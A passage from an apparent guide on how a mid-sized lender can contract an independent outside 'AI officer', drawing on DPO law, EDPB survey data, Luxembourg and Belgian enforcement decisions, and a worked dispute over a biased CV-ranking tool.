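Rotation does little if the client picks each new officer, because every candidate knows what happened to the last one. In the system that Kalkar and colleagues propose, the fund's administrator assigns the work by rotation or by competition among qualified bodies. A company can object to an assessor who has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it cannot pick one it expects to be lenient. The lender has no such administrator, but it can require the outgoing officer to give a final report to both the board and the successor,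 so that a more agreeable successor at least has to respond to the old warnings.

#### A ban on selling other services

A provider may hope to earn more from other work for the client than from the officer's fee. If the lender pays a firm €23,500 for the officer and €60,000 for legal work, a critical report puts €83,500 at risk. Brink and Storr apply a strict rule to one version of this problem, barring a company that provides significant IT support to a client from also supplying its DPO, even if a different employee does the work.

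The lender should bar the officer's firm from selling it other services during the contract and for a year afterwards, which it can do without anybody's help. The officer's colleagues would then not be trying to sell the lender anything else. The ban will put off some good bidders, and the officer will still depend on the €23,500, but it removes the larger incentive with little disadvantage to the lender.

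### Model clauses for the lender

The *Data Protection Officer Service Agreement*, a free template, opens by citing the GDPR article on service contracts. No equivalent article covers an AI officer's contract, so the lender has to write out every protection it wants the officer to have. A lawyer should adapt the wording below to national law. The figures are illustrative.

| Subject | Model wording |
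|---|---|
| Scope | The officer advises on, monitors and reports on the lender's use of AI, including the credit-scoring model, the CV-ranking tool and the customer-service agent. The officer does not approve systems or decide how the lender uses them. |
| No instructions | The lender may ask the officer to examine a matter and may set a reasonable deadline. It may not tell the officer how to examine it or what to conclude. |
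| Named person | The firm assigns [name] as officer. It may not remove, penalise or reward this person because of findings about the lender. |
| Fixed term | The first contract runs for two years and any renewal for four. The board decides on renewal at least six months before the end, and gives written reasons if it declines. |
| Termination | The lender may end the contract early only for a serious breach, a loss of the necessary skills or a conflict of interest that the firm does not remove within 30 days. The board must state the reason in writing, hear the officer and obtain the consent of a non-executive director. |
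| Payment | The lender pays each quarter in advance. No payment depends on a finding. |
| Own budget | The officer may spend up to €10,000 a year on outside tests and advice without further approval, but not on services from the officer's own firm. |
| Other services | The firm sells the lender no other services during the contract or for 12 months afterwards. |
| Use of reports | The lender may not publish extracts from a report that misrepresent its conclusions. |
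| Interference | The officer may record any attempt to influence a finding, report it to the board and keep the record for three years after the contract ends. |

WP29 recommends that the contract set out a DPO's precise tasks, and the EDPB suggests an "engagement letter" that also covers the conditions for the work. But if the lender can change the scope whenever it likes, it can remove the credit model as soon as the officer starts asking about it, so only the board should be able to narrow the scope, after reading the officer's comments.

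Naming an individual is important because the client may pressure the officer through the firm. For example, a dissatisfied manager can phone the firm's sales director and ask for somebody "more practical". WP29 extends the protection against unfair dismissal to each member of an outside firm who carries out a DPO's tasks. Brink and Storr add that a company cannot be a DPO, so a contract with a company must still lead to the appointment of an individual. They advise both sides to sign a written appointment. The lender can follow the same practice for its AI officer.

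The termination clause also needs a financial consequence. With a three-month notice period, the lender could remove an officer who criticizes it for €5,875 in fees. If the lender had to pay the fees for the rest of the term whenever it dismissed an officer without one of the stated reasons, removal with 18 months left would cost €35,250. A determined board could still remove the officer, but a single manager would find it hard to do so quietly. The stated reasons still let the lender dismiss an officer who misses reviews or does poor work, which is consistent with the limit the Court of Justice set in *Leistritz*.

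The officer's own budget would cover 80 hours of a specialist's time at €125 an hour, enough to check 240 rejected loan applications at 20 minutes each. The lender can ask for receipts and a summary of what the money bought, but requiring approval in advance would let the head of lending block a test. Training can be paid for out of the firm's fee, as the Düsseldorfer Kreis allows for external DPOs, so that it does not reduce the money available for tests.

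The contract should also limit the officer's liability for honest mistakes, for example to the amount the firm's insurance covers. Otherwise the lender could respond to an unwelcome finding by threatening a large claim.

Only the lender and the firm can enforce the contract, however well it is drafted. A firm will rarely sue a client over an independence clause, and it may agree to drop the clause if the client insists. Terms that take effect without a lawsuit, such as payment in advance and a second director's consent, therefore protect the officer's independence better than a general promise to respect it.

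The right to record interference can also protect the officer without a lawsuit. The EDPB recommends that DPOs be able to collect evidence when somebody interferes with their independence. Suppose the head of lending asks the AI officer to delete a paragraph about rejected seasonal workers, and mentions that the contract is due for renewal. The officer should write down the date and exactly what was said, keep both versions of the paragraph, and send a copy of the note to the non-executive director the same week. The record should leave out borrowers' names so that the lender cannot cite data protection to demand its deletion. The confidentiality clause must also let the officer show the record to a regulator. If the lender later declines to renew, the director will already know about the conversation when the board gives its reasons.

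## Giving an outside officer access to AI systems and decisions

An officer with a well-drafted contract can still fail if nobody tells them about a new AI system until it is in use. The GDPR requires organisations to involve their data protection officers in good time, so those officers' experience gives some idea of how well a right to information works in practice.

### How much DPOs get to know

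In the 2023 survey, the EDPB asked how often organisations involve or consult their DPO when they handle data protection issues. Across countries, the median share of respondents who answered "100 per cent of the time" was 22.5 per cent. The EDPB did not define "handling" an issue, so some respondents may have counted every customer request and others only large projects. An answer of 100 per cent can also be a bad sign, because it may include decisions that the DPO should have stayed out of.

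The EDPB also asked whether DPOs had enough information to do their job. A median of 41.9 per cent answered "always" and 44.2 per cent "most of the time". Officers who answered "most of the time" may still lack important information. For example, the lender could tell its officer about 19 routine changes but forget the twentieth, a new credit model that matters more than the others.

DPOs who answered for themselves were less satisfied than organisations. The table shows averages of the national figures.

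| Answer | Organisations | DPOs |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation always consults the DPO | 27.9% | 20.8% |
| It consults the DPO at least 75 per cent of the time | 53.7% | 52.4% |
| The DPO always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The DPO has enough information less often than "most of the time" | 6.3% | 11.5% |
| Staff have received a written description of the DPO's tasks | 82.0% | 66.2% |

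Organisations and DPOs broadly agree about consultation but not about information. Most authorities questioned only one of the two groups, so differences between countries may explain part of the gap. But managers can easily overestimate what their DPO knows, because they remember the information they passed on better than the information they left out. The DPOs' answers may also be too favourable, because they can't report missing information about systems they don't know exist. This problem is probably worse for external officers, who miss the conversations that employees overhear.

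The involvement of data protection officers (DPOs) in impact assessments varies widely. A median of 69.7 per cent of respondents said that their DPO monitors how their organisation carries them out, the lowest figure of any DPO task in the survey. In one country it was 31.4 per cent. Some organisations may never have needed an assessment. Others involved the DPO too much, as a median of 32.9 per cent had the DPO draft or carry out the assessment, which leaves the DPO reviewing their own work.

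An earlier EDPB inquiry into public bodies' use of cloud services found that most did not closely involve their DPO in the impact assessment. The lender buys AI much as an organisation buys a cloud service, so its purchasing process may not bring in the officer.

### The Luxembourg audits

Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, has examined in much more detail what it means to involve a DPO. In September 2018, four months after the GDPR began to apply, it opened 25 audits of companies and public bodies. Its inspectors sent questionnaires, visited the organisations and checked each against the same 11 objectives, which included the DPO's expertise, resources and independence. A panel of three commissioners decided the cases in 2021. It closed at least seven without finding a breach, including the one in the CNPD's *Délibération n° 02FR/2021 du 5 mars 2021* (2021), and imposed fines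 of up to €18,700 in others.

The head of the investigation expected DPOs to attend the relevant committees formally and at set intervals, including the management committee and the committees for projects, new products and security. The organisation also needed a written control plan setting out what the DPO would check, even if the checks had not started. The panel also relied on the EU guidelines, which advise organisations to consult the DPO as early as possible.

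The CNPD fined a bank €18,700 in *Délibération n° 41FR/2021 du 27 octobre 2021* (2021). The bank's in-house data protection officer (DPO) had a permanent invitation to the security committee, had attended a few other senior meetings, and helped with new products that raised data protection questions. The panel still found a breach, because the bank handled a large amount of personal data and had no rule on when the DPO would attend. The bank had no control plan, and the fine also covered failings in the DPO's independence and published contact details. During the case, the bank made its DPO a permanent member of six committees dealing with IT, risk and outsourcing.

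In the CNPD's *Délibération n° 36FR/2021 du 13 octobre 2021* (2021), an insurer argued that no law specified how often a data protection officer (DPO) must appear before management. The panel accepted that the GDPR does not always define its requirements strictly, but decided that the insurer had not shown that its DPO was properly involved. The DPO was not a member of the committee that met before each product launch.

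Another insurer had done better seven months earlier, although its DPO also attended most committees only when invited. According to the CNPD's *Délibération n° 10FR/2021 du 26 mars 2021* (2021), the insurer said its project managers had to complete a questionnaire for every project or significant change and send it to the DPO. The panel found no evidence that the company had left the DPO out.

The two insurers' cases are hard to reconcile completely. In March the panel looked for evidence that the DPO had been excluded, while in October it expected the company to prove that the DPO had been included. The lender should prepare for the stricter approach. It should also copy the questionnaire, because an officer on a committee sees only what managers bring to it, while a compulsory form covers smaller projects too.

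#### Two DPOs from outside the organisation

At least one of the audited organisations, a public body, had an external DPO. He was a lawyer with a data protection certificate, and the CNPD did not doubt his expertise. The CNPD's *Délibération n° 38FR/2021 du 15 octobre 2021* (2021) describes his role as essentially "reactive". He acted mainly at the client's request and attended regular meetings only if the client thought it necessary.

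The client objected to this description, citing the officer's timesheets. He had worked 20 hours in September 2018, between 50 and 58 hours in each of the next three months, and more than 100 hours a month from January to March 2019. The inspectors first visited on 24 January, so the audit may have increased the client's demand for his time. He averaged 73.6 hours a month, more than four times the 16 hours that the lender plans to buy. The panel still found that the client had not shown that it involved him properly or gave him enough resources. The timesheets did not show that he had learned of each project early enough to influence it.

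The client had also paid law and audit firms to check its compliance. The panel allowed this but said the DPO must help plan such checks and follow the work. If the lender hires a specialist to test its credit model, the AI officer should therefore help choose the tests and see the full results.

The panel fined the public body €18,000, partly for lacking a control plan and for having contact details that were hard to find. The body's board called the external appointment a failed attempt and gave the job to an employee. He had a standing invitation to the executive committee's fortnightly meetings, and data protection became a regular item at quarterly board meetings, but he had no initial training in law, data protection or IT. He spent about 70 per cent of his time on the role, and the panel ordered the body to give him more resources and to organise his monitoring properly. The employee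 had better access than the external DPO but less expertise. The body could have given the external DPO the same standing invitation.

In the second case, the DPO worked for a corporate group, outside the Luxembourg company that the CNPD audited. The company's only lawyer was the local contact, who received every data protection question first and passed it on to the DPO when the lawyer thought it necessary. The DPO was not on the company's data protection committee and learned of its discussions from the minutes and the contact.

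In the CNPD's *Délibération n° 18FR/2021 du 31 mai 2021* (2021), the panel called the data protection officer's (DPO's) involvement indirect and fined the company €18,000, partly for other breaches. The company had sent monthly reports and told the DPO about security incidents, but the panel objected that the DPO heard of a committee's proposals only after it had made them. An AI officer who relies on one employee for information could easily be in the same position.

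These fines are small compared with the legal maximum for such breaches, which is €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. DataGuidance's *Luxembourg* (2022) reports a fine of €15,400 in another of the audits, for similar failings. At the €125 an hour used earlier, a fine of €18,700 would pay for about 150 hours of an officer's time, less than the lender needs in a year. A company that cared only about the cost could risk the fine, so the lender needs a better reason to give its officer access, such as finding a faulty model before it rejects hundreds of borrowers.

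### What AI makes harder to see

The Luxembourg remedies work best for projects that somebody plans and brings to a meeting, but a company can start using AI without either step. A recruiter with 80 applications to read may paste them into a free chatbot and ask for the best ten. There is no contract, invoice or project form, and the recruiter may not think of it as introducing an AI system. A supplier can also add an AI feature to software that the lender has used for years. An officer who checks only purchases will miss both.

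Systems the lender knows about can also change without notice. In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) argues that organisations can add committees and policies while losing control of their AI. One proposed cause is dependence on outside suppliers, who may update a model in ways the customer cannot fully see, although the customer remains accountable for the results. Another is divided authority. In Frimpong's example of AI lending, technical staff run the infrastructure, compliance and legal staff handle the rules and liability, a data team manages the datasets, and operational managers act on the results. An outside officer would have to collect information from all of them.

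Frimpong offers no data to test this hypothesis. Its most doubtful claim is that growing regulation helps cause the loss of control. A lender that bought a credit model in an unregulated market would probably know even less about its updates, and legal duties can give customers a reason to demand information. The point about suppliers is more convincing and does not depend on the rest of the argument.

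Much of the evidence about an AI system is in its logs, the automatic records of its inputs, outputs and changes. A lender may have a written policy that loan officers review every rejection, but the logs may show that they confirm most of them within ten seconds. If the lender keeps logs only for the six-month legal minimum, the record of a decision will be gone by the time an applicant complains after eight months. That minimum does not normally cover the customer-service agent, so the lender has to secure the agent's logs by contract.

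The lender may also be unable to show the officer how the credit model works, because the supplier has never shown the lender. An officer can still learn a good deal by testing a system from outside. For the CV-ranking tool, the officer could write 20 pairs of CVs that differ only in that one has a two-year career break. If the break made no difference, each CV in a pair would be equally likely to rank higher, and the chance of the CV with the break ranking lower in at least 18 of the 20 pairs would be about 1 in 5,000. That result would therefore be strong evidence of a problem. It would not explain the cause, though, and the officer would find only problems they thought to test for. The supplier's terms may also forbid such tests.

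Regulators want early access for similar reasons. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a September report by Ireland's Data Protection Commission on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss products with the regulator before they start to process personal data. The regulator, which supervises many of the largest technology companies in the EU, wants to find serious risks before a launch. It reports a significant increase in these discussions about AI, partly because of generative AI. But a voluntary process covers only products that companies bring to it. The lender also does not learn from a supplier's discussions with a regulator how a product will work with the lender's own customers, so its officer still needs to see the system before it goes live.

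### Objections to letting an outsider in

An outside officer is one more person who can lose borrowers' data, and the lender's security manager may object for that reason. An officer with many clients is also an attractive target, because one stolen laptop could expose data from all of them. The lender can reduce the risk by having the officer read files on the lender's own systems, through an account that cannot change records or download them in bulk. It can also hide names and addresses by default, since the officer rarely needs them to check whether a rejection made sense. It should log what the officer opens. These measures take some time, and the lender must make sure that the officer can still get in quickly during an incident.

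Confidentiality is harder to settle when the information belongs to a supplier. The supplier of the credit model may fear that the officer will reveal its methods to a competitor, particularly if the officer also advises that competitor's customers. The officer can sign a confidentiality agreement directly with the supplier, or read sensitive documents in a supervised online room without keeping copies. For most of the work, test results and a list of known limitations would be more useful than the model's code. If the supplier refuses to provide even these, the lender should consider that a reason to buy from another supplier.

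The law may sometimes justify a stricter limit on access. Article 4a of the AI Act, for example, may bar an outside officer from seeing the sensitive data used in a bias test. An employee could then run the test while the officer reviews the method and the overall results. The officer would depend on that employee to apply the method correctly, so a second employee should repeat part of the work.

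Managers may also worry that staff will speak less openly to an outsider, or that the officer's notes will reach a regulator or a court. Some staff may be more guarded at first. But a fault remains even if staff withhold information about it, and the lender will find it harder to defend a decision that nobody examined.

Security and confidentiality are good reasons to control how the officer reads a record, but poor reasons to hide that a system exists or that its supplier has changed it. The lender can test an objection to giving the officer access by asking whether it would restrict its financial auditor in the same way. If the auditor may see the loan files under certain safeguards, the officer should normally be able to see them under the same ones.

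### An access schedule for the lender

The lender can list what it will provide, and when, in a schedule to the officer's contract. The time limits below are examples. Each item needs a sign of failure that the officer or the board can spot without help from the manager who withheld the information.

| Item | What the lender provides | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| System register | A monthly list of every AI tool in use, with its owner, supplier, version and purpose | The officer finds an unlisted tool in expense claims or network records |
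| Notice before changes | A form for every new system, new use or planned update, sent 30 days ahead with any test results | The version number in the logs changes, but the officer has no form |
| Meetings | A standing invitation to meetings on purchasing, new products and security | The minutes record a decision about AI at a meeting for which the officer got no invitation or papers |
| Logs | An account with which the officer can choose and read records | Staff choose the records, or the officer waits weeks for them |
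| Incident alerts | An automatic copy of every alert that the lender's own staff receive | The officer first hears of an incident from a customer's complaint |
| Supplier contracts | The right to notice, documents, logs and tests, including for the lender's outside advisers | The supplier refuses to answer because the officer is not an employee |
| Inside contact | A named employee with three hours a week for the task, and a deputy | Almost everything the officer knows comes from this one person |

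#### The register

The lender can compare two lists to estimate how many tools the register is missing. Suppose that staff name 12 AI tools in a survey, the IT department finds 10 in its network records, and 6 tools appear on both lists. Staff named 6 of the 10 tools in the network records, or 60 per cent. If they named the same share of all the tools in use, the total would be 12 divided by 0.6, or 20. The two lists together contain 16 different tools, so about four would be missing from both.

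This estimate assumes that a tool's appearance on one list does not affect its chance of appearing on the other. If a recruiter uses a chatbot on a private phone and doesn't mention it in the survey, the chatbot will appear on neither list, so the true number is probably higher. People who expect a reprimand will keep quiet, so the lender should promise not to punish staff who report a tool they already use, though it can still ban the tool.

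#### Notice of changes

An officer who comes in for two consecutive days a month may be away for four weeks at a time. With only two weeks' notice, an update could go live before the officer hears of it. Thirty days' notice avoids this if the form is sent directly to the officer and not held until the next visit.

When an update cannot wait, such as a security fix, the lender should install it, tell the officer the same day and run the tests afterwards. If most updates are treated as emergencies, someone is probably using the exception to avoid the notice period. The officer can check by counting how many of the past year's changes came with full notice.

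The lender can give 30 days' notice only if its suppliers give it at least as much. A supplier that updates the customer-service agent every week is unlikely to agree to that for each small change. The contract could require notice of changes to the underlying language model or to what the agent is allowed to do, and allow smaller changes if the agent passes its fixed set of test requests.

#### Logs and alerts

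The officer should pick application numbers at random and ask for the complete records. If the head of lending selects 30 rejected applications for the officer, they may be the 30 best explained. The annual work plan can serve as the control plan that the CNPD expected if it states which logs the officer will check in which month. The lender should also agree with its DPO on how long to keep the logs, because older logs help with late complaints but contain personal data.

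A lack of alerts is hard to interpret. If the lender averages two incidents a year and they happen independently, the chance of a year without any is about 14 per cent, so one quiet year proves little. The chance of two quiet years in a row is only about 2 per cent. By then the officer should suspect that staff are not reporting incidents, or that nobody is looking for them. A practice alert once a year would show whether alerts reach the officer.

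#### Suppliers

The lender can most easily negotiate rights to information from suppliers before it buys a system or when it renews a contract. These rights should also cover the suppliers' own suppliers, since the firm that sells the customer-service agent may rent the language model from another company and learn of changes only when they happen.

A lender with 400 staff has little bargaining power with a large supplier. It may do better by joining other customers to ask for the same terms, or by accepting a standard set of test results instead of inspecting the system itself. If the supplier refuses both, the officer should record what they could not check. A report that calls the credit model satisfactory without mentioning that the supplier withheld its test results would mislead the board.

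#### The inside contact

The contact can save an outsider many hours by explaining who runs each system and where its records are. The risk is that one busy person decides which questions reach the officer, as happened with the DPO at the company in Luxembourg that relied on its only lawyer. The lender should therefore let the officer contact any employee directly, and let any employee contact the officer without telling the contact first. Change forms and alerts should go to the officer and the contact at the same time.

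The contact also needs time for the work. The CNPD criticised the Luxembourg company for not working out how many hours its lawyer needed for data protection alongside other duties. If the lender's contact spent three hours a week on the work, that would come to 138 hours over 46 working weeks, almost three-quarters of the officer's own 188 hours. The lender should include this time in the cost of outsourcing. The head of lending should not be the contact, because the manager responsible for the credit model would then control what the officer learns about it.

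## Making sure the officer's advice is heard and answered

An officer who finds a fault in the CV-ranking tool cannot order anyone to fix it. Under the GDPR, a data protection officer (DPO) can advise but not veto, so the DPO's influence depends on reaching decision-makers. It also depends on a record of what they did with the advice, because managers can easily forget a warning they never have to answer. An AI officer has only the authority the contract grants.

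### What the survey reveals about influence

DPOs must report directly to top management, but an average of 16.9 per cent of respondents in the 2023 survey said their organisation expects no such regular reports. The share was 30 per cent or more in four member states. The most common answer, at 44.5 per cent, was one or two reports a year, and about 30 per cent of respondents said three or more.

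Some organisations that expect no regular reports may still let the DPO approach the board at any time. But the EDPB notes that three authorities found DPOs reporting to lower levels of management, and at least one authority saw an organisation chart with only a dotted line between the DPO and top management. A yearly report is also slow. If the lender's officer reported every January and found a fault in February, the board might not hear of it for 11 months.

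A median of 53.9 per cent of respondents said that their organisation follows the DPO's opinions "very well". On average, 60.7 per cent of organisations gave this answer, compared with 47.3 per cent of DPOs. As with the answers on information, national differences may explain part of the gap. Only 0.3 per cent of organisations rated their record as poor or very poor, but the EDPB would not have expected many to admit this to a regulator.

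The Belgian answers were much less favourable. According to the EDPB's *Appendix 1.2*, about 27 per cent of Belgian respondents rated their organisation's record of following the DPO's opinions as intermediate or worse. The Austrian authority had the impression that banks listen to their DPOs, but it based this on the banks' own answers.

Even an honest answer of "very well" is weak evidence of influence, because an organisation could accept every suggestion about staff training and reject the one that would delay a profitable launch. Cases in which management changed its plans because of advice that was expensive to follow would be better evidence, but the survey did not collect any.

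The figures on recorded reasons are more useful, because a regulator can ask to see the records. A median of 34.6 per cent of respondents said their organisation always records why it did not follow the DPO's advice. On average, 8 per cent said it never does, and 26 per cent gave no answer. Some of these organisations may never have rejected any advice. Among respondents who answered, about half said "always" and 11 per cent "never". The 2017 EU guidelines on DPOs recommend recording the reasons as good practice, but the GDPR does not expressly require it. A recorded reason shows that somebody considered the advice, though the reason may be bad.

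### Two Belgian decisions on reporting lines

In June 2020, several Belgian coastal towns began counting visitors with smart cameras to help manage crowds during the Covid-19 pandemic. Westtoer, a provincial tourism body, had arranged the contract. Belgium's data protection authority, the Autorité de protection des données, examined the project in its *Décision quant au fond 24/2021* (2021).

The DPO's advice on the cameras seems to have arrived in time. The DPO sent a detailed written opinion on the impact assessment on 18 June, a week before Westtoer's director general and board chair signed the assessment. The authority therefore rejected its inspectors' finding that Westtoer had not properly sought this advice.

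The authority still found a breach of the duty to report directly to top management. Westtoer had made an employee the DPO's contact person. This employee consulted the DPO by phone or email when needed and received the DPO's advice. Westtoer argued that the employee had a right and a duty to tell senior managers about important points, but that arrangement lets the contact person decide what is important. The authority issued a reprimand, which also covered how Westtoer's website had obtained consent to cookies.

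The authority's findings do not establish whether this DPO was external, but several details would fit an external appointment. The DPO had no other duties at Westtoer and dealt with it through a contact person, and the inspectors complained that they could not tell how many agencies the DPO advised.

The DPO was clearly external in *Beslissing ten gronde 110/2023* (2023), a decision by the same authority under its Dutch name, Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit. Two employees of a municipal school complained in 2018 that the school had published documents about them on its online platform. The authority dismissed the complaint because the events predated the GDPR, but its inspectors had found wider problems at the municipality.

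An outside support centre supplied the DPO and could call on a pool of privacy experts. The municipality had bought 120 hours a year for all its services, including schools, housing and social services. At a hearing in June 2023, the DPO said she dealt mainly with an IT employee and usually reported to that person. She had not been in direct contact with the municipal executive about her work.

The authority accepted that the support centre had the necessary expertise, but it considered 120 hours completely inadequate and pointed out that many data protection questions go beyond IT. It found that the municipality had breached Article 39(1), which lists the DPO's tasks, by not ensuring that the DPO could carry them out properly. (The Westtoer decision relied on Article 38(3), the rule on direct reporting.) The authority gave the municipality three months to submit an action plan that examined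 how the DPO could get enough time and direct access to the highest level.

The authority fined neither organisation. According to the EDPB, some countries do not allow fines against public bodies, so the authority did not necessarily consider the breaches minor.

The lender could easily repeat the municipality's mistake, because someone in the IT department is an obvious contact for an AI officer. The officer should send each report directly to the board and copy the contact, and the board should record in its minutes that it discussed the report. If the contact forwards the reports instead, the board cannot tell whether it has received all of them.

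### Whether managers listen more to an outsider

An external officer's wider experience can give their advice more weight. If the officer has seen other clients stop using a similar CV-ranking tool, the lender's managers may take the warning more seriously than they would from a junior colleague. The officer can also criticise the head of human resources more freely, because they aren't seeking promotion at the lender and don't share an office with her.

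In-house officers can lose their jobs for criticising their employer. *Il faut sauver le soldat DPO* (Rasle, 2023) gathers testimonies about in-house DPOs whose employers had dismissed them or pushed them to resign. Rasle was looking for extreme cases and set aside everyday complaints such as "nobody listens to me", so the testimonies do not show how often this happens. An external officer who criticises a client risks a contract, which may be only a small part of the provider's income.

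But an outsider is easier to ignore. An employee can raise a concern again over lunch, or notice that a manager has misunderstood it. If the lender's officer sends an opinion at the end of a two-day visit, the head of human resources can leave it unanswered for four weeks or dismiss it by saying that the officer does not understand the business. The Belgian municipality's DPO had expert support and still never reached the executive. An employee reporting to the IT department might have had the same problem, but would have had more chances to get around it.

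Research on DPOs, including the EDPB survey, does not settle the question. *We Are Not There Yet* (von Davier, Kollnig and colleagues, 2023) reports how eight privacy professionals, two of whom had "data protection officer" in their job title, described their work. They often acted as auditors and critics inside their organisations and occasionally had to oppose decisions that broke the law. Opposing such decisions is probably easier for somebody with less to lose, but a study of eight people is too small to compare outsiders with employees.

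An outsider is probably better at delivering an unwelcome message but worse at making sure the lender acts on it. The lender can reduce this problem by setting a deadline for answering the officer's advice, and by letting the officer meet the non-executive directors once or twice a year without the managers whose systems are under review.

### What the officer can do when managers say no

#### Written dissent

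The officer should first put the disagreement in writing. Half a page is usually enough to state the fault, the recommended action and the likely harm if the lender does nothing. Under the 2017 guidelines, a DPO should be able to make a dissenting opinion clear to top management and to the people making the decision. The lender can give its AI officer the same right in the contract.

Managers may prefer to hear bad news by phone because a rejected applicant's lawyer might obtain a written warning. But after a phone call, the officer cannot prove that they gave the warning, and managers cannot prove that they considered it.

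#### The board

If the manager still refuses, the officer should be able to go to the board without the manager's permission. The lender's officer writes four reports a year, but an urgent dispute cannot wait up to three months, so the contract should also let the officer request a meeting within ten working days.

Directors are more likely to notice a dispute in a short report. In its French template for a DPO's activity report, Lexing (2026) suggests opening with a one- or two-page summary that includes the main warnings and risks, key figures and plans for the following year. The lender should add a list of every open recommendation, with its date and any answer from management, so that directors can easily see when one has gone unanswered in three consecutive reports.

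#### The regulator

Article 39 lets a DPO consult the supervisory authority on any matter. DPOs have a duty of confidentiality, but under the 2017 guidelines it does not stop them from seeking the authority's advice. Companies may still discourage such contact. One of the professionals who spoke to von Davier and colleagues could not deal with regulators directly, because the company left that to its legal team. A company that imposed this rule on its DPO would undermine the DPO's role as the authority's contact point.

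An AI officer has no equivalent right under the AI Act, and an ordinary confidentiality clause may forbid the officer from approaching an authority. The contract should therefore list the authorities the officer may approach and state whether the officer must warn the board first. If the dispute involves personal data, as one about the CV-ranking tool would, the AI officer can also tell the lender's DPO, who can consult the supervisory authority.

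EU whistleblowing law may help in serious cases. It protects contractors as well as employees, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. But it covers reports of breaches of the law, so a disagreement about good practice may not qualify. It also leaves lawyers' professional secrecy intact, so an officer who acts as the lender's lawyer may be less free to report than a consultant would be.

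Confidentiality still prevents the officer from telling most other people about the fault, including rejected applicants, and from naming the lender to warn another client. If the officer has promised the tool's supplier not to share its test results, they may also be unable to show the lender's board the evidence for their advice. Any confidentiality agreement with the supplier should therefore allow disclosure to the board and to regulators.

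#### Resignation

Resigning makes sense when the lender prevents the officer from doing the job, for example by repeatedly withholding records or altering reports. It makes less sense after one lost argument, because the lender would then have nobody to check whether the harm occurs. An officer who resigns should explain why in the final report to the board and the successor.

When a DPO leaves, the organisation must give the supervisory authority the successor's contact details, so the authority can at least see that someone new holds the post. The AI Act does not require this notice for an AI officer.

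### Advice, explanation or a power to pause

The lender can choose how much authority to give the officer. Three levels are realistic:

| Level | What happens after the officer objects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Management may proceed without answering | Silence costs management nothing |
| Comply or explain | Management follows the advice or gives written reasons by a deadline | The reasons may be empty |
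| Power to pause | The deployment stops until the officer or the board lifts the pause | The officer takes part in the decision |

The least the lender can give the officer is the right to advise managers, and many data protection officers (DPOs) seem to have little more than that. This may be enough where managers already trust the officer, but it fails when a manager would rather not discuss the problem, which is when the lender most needs oversight.

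Under a comply-or-explain rule, management can reject the officer's advice but must explain why. The rule works only if a named executive signs the explanation and the explanation addresses the officer's evidence. A reply that says only "We have considered your advice" is not enough. An explanation cannot excuse a breach of the law, so the officer should say which recommendations the law requires and which are matters of judgement.

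Giving the officer the power to pause a system could prevent harm that occurs while people are still writing to each other. But an officer who can stop a launch helps decide when and how the lender uses the system, and must later review the results of that decision. For a DPO, helping to make that decision comes close to determining the means of processing, which the *X-FAB Dresden* judgment forbids. Managers may also treat the lack of a pause as approval. If the credit model later proves faulty, they can blame the officer for not stopping it, which gives the officer a reason to play down the fault.

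A short pause for missing information is easier to defend than a pause based on the officer's opinion of the system. Suppose the lender's management requires test results before any system goes live. An officer who points out that the results are missing is applying management's rule, but one who blocks the launch because the error rate is too high is deciding how much risk the lender should take.

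The officer would also be poorly placed to hold an open-ended power to impose a pause. The officer is at the lender two days a month, and might impose a pause and then be unavailable to lift it. A provider could face a claim for the cost of the delay, and a provider that feared losing the contract might never use the power.

The lender can get most of the benefit by adding an automatic hold to a comply-or-explain rule. If the officer objects to a planned launch, the launch waits until the responsible executive answers in writing. Any written answer ends the hold immediately, even one that rejects the objection, so the officer has no veto. Urgent security fixes should be exempt. A system already in use would keep running, but if it were causing serious harm, the officer would have to alert the employees who can switch it off.

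### A dispute over the CV-ranking tool

Suppose the lender has adopted this rule, with a deadline of ten working days. About 150 people apply for each vacancy, and recruiters read only the 30 CVs the tool ranks highest. The officer tests the tool with 20 pairs of CVs that are identical except for a career break in one, and the tool ranks the CV with the break lower in 18 of the pairs.

On 3 March the officer sends an opinion to the head of human resources. The officer explains that more women than men take career breaks, so the ranking may amount to indirect sex discrimination, which EU equality law prohibits unless the employer can justify it. That law already applies, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. The officer recommends that the lender stop using the ranking until the tool passes the test, read every CV for the five vacancies now open, and review two vacancies it filled in February.

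The head of human resources objects to the extra work. Reading the other 120 CVs at four minutes each would take eight hours per vacancy, or 40 hours in all. She also expects an update from the supplier on 20 April. On 5 March she replies that the lender has noted the advice and that the tool "only supports" its recruiters.

The officer does not accept this as an answer. A recruiter can correct the ranking of an applicant in 25th place but never sees the one in 90th. On 10 March the officer sends the opinion and the reply to the managing director, with a copy to the non-executive director named in the contract. The managing director answers on 17 March, the last day allowed:

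| Recommendation | Answer | Recorded reason | Officer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using the ranking until the tool passes the test | Accepted | The test result is strong evidence of a fault | None |
| Read every CV in full for the five open vacancies | Partly accepted | Recruiters will first check all 150 CVs for the required qualification, then read the 60 or so that have it | Agrees, if the check ignores employment dates |
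| Review the two vacancies filled in February | Rejected | The lender has already filled both jobs | Dissents, because rejected applicants may have legal claims |

The managing director proposed a good alternative to reading every CV in full, which is to check all 150 for half a minute each and read 60 of them. This takes five and a quarter hours per vacancy. The recruiters already spend two hours per vacancy on the top 30, so the five vacancies need about 16 extra hours instead of 40. The officer had not thought of this alternative, partly because they know less about recruitment than the lender does. If the officer had been able to impose the original recommendation, the result would have been worse.

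The reason for rejecting the February review, that somebody now has the job, is weaker because it does not address the point about legal claims. The officer therefore takes the matter to the board. In April the board decides not to reopen the appointments, but it orders staff to keep the records and asks an employment lawyer to assess the risk. The minutes record the officer's dissent and the board's reasons.

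After the supplier's update, the officer repeats the test on 28 April. The CV with the break now ranks lower in 11 of the 20 pairs. If the break made no difference, that CV would still rank lower in 11 or more pairs about 41 per cent of the time, so the test provides no real evidence of a remaining fault. But a tool that still ranked the CV with the break lower 65 per cent of the time would produce a result of 11 or fewer in about one test in four. The officer therefore advises the lender to test more pairs before it uses the ranking again, and the ten-day period for an answer restarts.

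If the officer could only give advice, the reply of 5 March could have ended the matter. An officer with the power to pause the ranking could have stopped it on 3 March, two weeks before the managing director did. To avoid that delay, the lender could bar recruiters from finalising any shortlist based on the ranking while an objection about discrimination is unanswered.

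## Judging whether an outsourced arrangement works

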